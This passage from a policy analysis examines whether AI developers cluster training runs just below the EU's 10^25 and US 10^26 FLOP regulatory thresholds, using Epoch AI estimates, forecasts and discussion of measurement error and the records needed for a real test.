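| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| more than 2 × 10^26 | 1 | Grok-3 |
| at least 10^25, no figure | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Epoch lists nine models that are above the EU trigger of 10^25 by no more than a factor of two. It has no count for the range just below the trigger, because it was searching for models above it. Its notes put Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 and describe Yi Lightning, Llama-3 70B and Meta's video generator Movie Gen as just under 10^25. Epoch also identified 22 models that it believes are below the trigger but that it can't rule out being above it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of models above 10^24 in mid-2025 at 50 to 100. Subtracting the 33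 that Epoch lists above 10^25 leaves 17 to 67 models between 10^24 and 10^25, a range too wide to show whether there is an excess just below the trigger.

Six of the nine models in the first row have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where bunching should leave a gap. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is in that range because of an assumption. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 10^25.

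Four models are within a factor of two below the American trigger of 10^26, and one is within a factor of two above it. None of the four is close to the trigger; the nearest, GPT-4.5, is at 6.4 × 10^25.

### Before and after each law

Most of the models on Epoch's list came out before developers had to comply with the rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Five of the six models just above 10^25 came out by March 2024, before the AI Act was in force. Inflection-2 came out in November 2023, the month before EU negotiators agreed on the Act, so its developer can't have been responding to the final trigger.

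Developers could have anticipated the EU duties. Mistral, a French company, was a plausible candidate for staying below the trigger, since it sells in Europe, is much smaller than its American rivals, and had trained Mistral Large with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But in July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10^25. The duties were still a year away and both figures are rough, so this is only weak evidence that the trigger didn't limit Mistral's training compute.

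The 2023 executive order set a reporting trigger of 10^26 operations that lasted almost fifteen months. No model on the list with a compute figure crossed it in that time. Grok-3, the first that did, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. A training run of that size takes months, so xAI must have done much of it while the order was still in force. No earlier model with a compute figure came close to the trigger. The largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used about half that amount.

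### The forecasts

A forecast that ignores the law could estimate how many models there would be without a trigger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project how much compute developers will use in total, then divide it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

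Their starting point in April 2025 was about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch's list from a few months later has 33 and two, which is consistent but covers too short a period to test the forecast. One of the two models above 10^26 on Epoch's list is Claude Opus 4, which came out in May, so Epoch must have lowered its estimate for one of the original pair. That was presumably GPT-4.5, which a note in the list still groups with Grok-3 as "next-generation". A researcher comparing the two counts could mistake such a revision for a change in developers' behavior.

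Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will be above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027. The projection is about 10 models in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

Kumar and Manning note that their forecast would be too high if the rules made companies less willing to release models above a trigger. But bunching below the 10^25 line would remove only a handful of models, too few to detect when the forecast range is about 200 models wide. A total well below the median could instead mean that spending on AI had grown more slowly than expected.

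### No admissions and no public register

The closest thing to direct evidence is a prediction by FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute. It told an EU consultation that developers "could and probably will" optimize their models to fall below the separate, lower limit for counting as a general-purpose model. It didn't name any developer that had done so.

The lack of admissions is weak evidence that developers don't trim training runs to stay below the triggers. A developer that did so would have no reason to announce it, unlike Nvidia with its export-compliant chips.

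Official notifications would be more useful, since EU developers must tell the Commission when a model crosses the trigger. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have published one, or even a count. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The office therefore has its own list of these models, but models that stopped just short of the trigger need not be on it.

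### Why a cluster could go unnoticed

If models were spread evenly on a ratio scale in the absence of a rule, there would be as many between 1 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 and 4 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning's historical data roughly fit this pattern. Epoch's list has 23 models with compute figures between 10^25 and 10^26. With an even spread, that count implies about one model within 10% below the EU trigger and about two between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25.

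If both developers just above the line had stayed below it, there would be three models just below and none just above. With perfect data, that pattern would suggest bunching but not prove it, because three models scattered at random across the two ranges would all land in the lower one about one time in thirty.

For models without published details, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the test models had true values of 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24, below the EU trigger, but Epoch's estimates were 20 × 10^24 and 15 × 10^24, above it.

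An error of up to a factor of two in either direction is enough to hide a cluster completely. Suppose ten developers all stopped at 0.95 × 10^25. The estimates for their models would range from about half the trigger to almost twice the trigger. If errors of every size in that range were equally likely, about five of the ten models would appear to be above the trigger, and probably no more than one would appear to be within 10% below it.

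Widening the band to run from half to twice the trigger would catch nearly all of the scattered estimates, but it would also include the sizes developers originally planned. A developer that cut a run from 1.2 to 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP would stay inside the band, so the count wouldn't change.

Some estimates could be off by much more than a factor of two. Epoch AI labels the best records in its database "Confident", which means accurate within a factor of three. "Likely" means within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within thirty. State permit files, by comparison, often give a plant's potential emissions to a fraction of a ton.

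Developers also disclose less than they used to. All eight models on the list without a figure were released in late 2024 or 2025, and Epoch AI doesn't apply its benchmark method to reasoning models such as o3, because they improve their answers by using more compute when they respond. As of September 2026, Epoch still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, someone would have trained a model with more than six times Grok 4's compute by September 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether training runs stopped growing or developers no longer reveal how much compute they use.

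Coverage is probably worst near the EU trigger, where bunching is most likely. Epoch's forecasts rely on a dataset of "notable" models, which are typically state of the art, widely used or highly cited. At least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, but only 156 counted as notable. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, but the largest known run now uses about fifty times as much compute, and a specialized model trained with 10^25 FLOP could easily go unnoticed.

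Late reporting could also create a false effect. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their data because models enter the database months after release. If researchers compared the periods before and after August 2025 too soon, they would find models missing after the rule began even if it had changed nothing.

### GPT-5 and other reasons for smaller runs

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU duties began. It probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. A researcher who simply compared models from before and after the duties began could attribute the drop in compute to the law.

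Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a more convincing explanation. Developers train a language model first on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then on more selective tasks (post-training). New reasoning methods had improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and computing for experiments, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a better model.

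The EU trigger probably wasn't why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-4.5's successor. To get below that trigger, OpenAI would have had to use less than a sixth of the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4.5. By the same estimate, GPT-4.5 was already below 10^26, so OpenAI didn't need to use less compute for its successor to stay under that threshold.

Smaller models cost less each time someone uses them, which may have contributed. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could also have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

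Chip supply limits the largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Most of its computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A company may therefore choose a smaller final run even while its total computing grows.

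Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, xAI's site near Memphis. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out in December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Export controls and efficient methods explain that figure better than the EU trigger of 10^25 FLOP, since a developer aiming to stay just below the trigger could have used three times as much. Cost can also keep smaller companies well below the trigger.

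All of these pressures make models smaller, but none gives a developer a reason to stop at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP rather than at 0.7 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^25. Only a concentration of models just below the threshold would distinguish avoiding regulation from ordinary economics, and current compute estimates are too rough to show one.

The shift toward post-training makes outside estimates of training compute even rougher. Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives only the pretraining compute, which was accurate enough when pretraining used a hundred times as much compute as post-training. If a developer now uses equal compute for both, a model that outsiders estimate at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP actually used 1.8 × 10^25.

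### The records a real test would need

A researcher would need these records for each training run:

- **Total compute with error bounds.** To find a cluster within 10% of the line, the figures have to be accurate to within a few percent.
- **Runs well below the trigger.** A reporting floor of 10^24, for example, would show the distribution on both sides of the EU line.
- **Runs from before the rule.** Developers would have to report older models using the same counting method.
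- **What the total includes.** Post-training should be a separate entry, along with any compute spent on a larger model that generated training data for this one.
- **Planned compute and the date of the plan.** A run planned at 1.2 × 10^25 that ended at 0.99 would deserve a closer look.
- **Where the developer sells the model.** Models sold only outside the EU don't face its rules, so they shouldn't bunch at its trigger.

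The last item would provide a control group. If models sold only in China clustered below 10^25 as often as those sold in Europe, the cause would more likely be a round-number target or a standard size of computing cluster than the AI Act.

Data on planned compute is harder to get. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pretraining. A regulator could then compare the plan with the finished run. But if a developer chose 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP from the start, the comparison would show no reduction.

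A public format for most of these records already exists. Epoch's database has fields for post-training compute, the method of estimation, and lower and upper bounds on training compute, according to DataHub's *All AI Models*. Accurate figures from developers are still missing.

The AI Office could collect many records of training compute, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training, even below the systemic-risk trigger. But the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for these developers, published by the European Commission (2025), exempts qualifying free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption gives open-source developers an extra reason to stay below the trigger and removes the documentation that would show whether they do. The Toxics Release Inventory also lacks records below its threshold,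 where a cluster would form.

Someone would also have to check the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Checks would matter most near a threshold, where developers have the most reason to choose a favorable counting method.

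The small sample should grow with time. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply roughly 50 more models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028. If they were spread evenly on a ratio scale, about five would be between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25 and about two would be within 10% below the trigger. If the developers of all five kept their models just below the trigger instead, there would be seven models just below it and none just above, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries. If only two or three did so, the result would still be ambiguous, even with accurate figures for every model.
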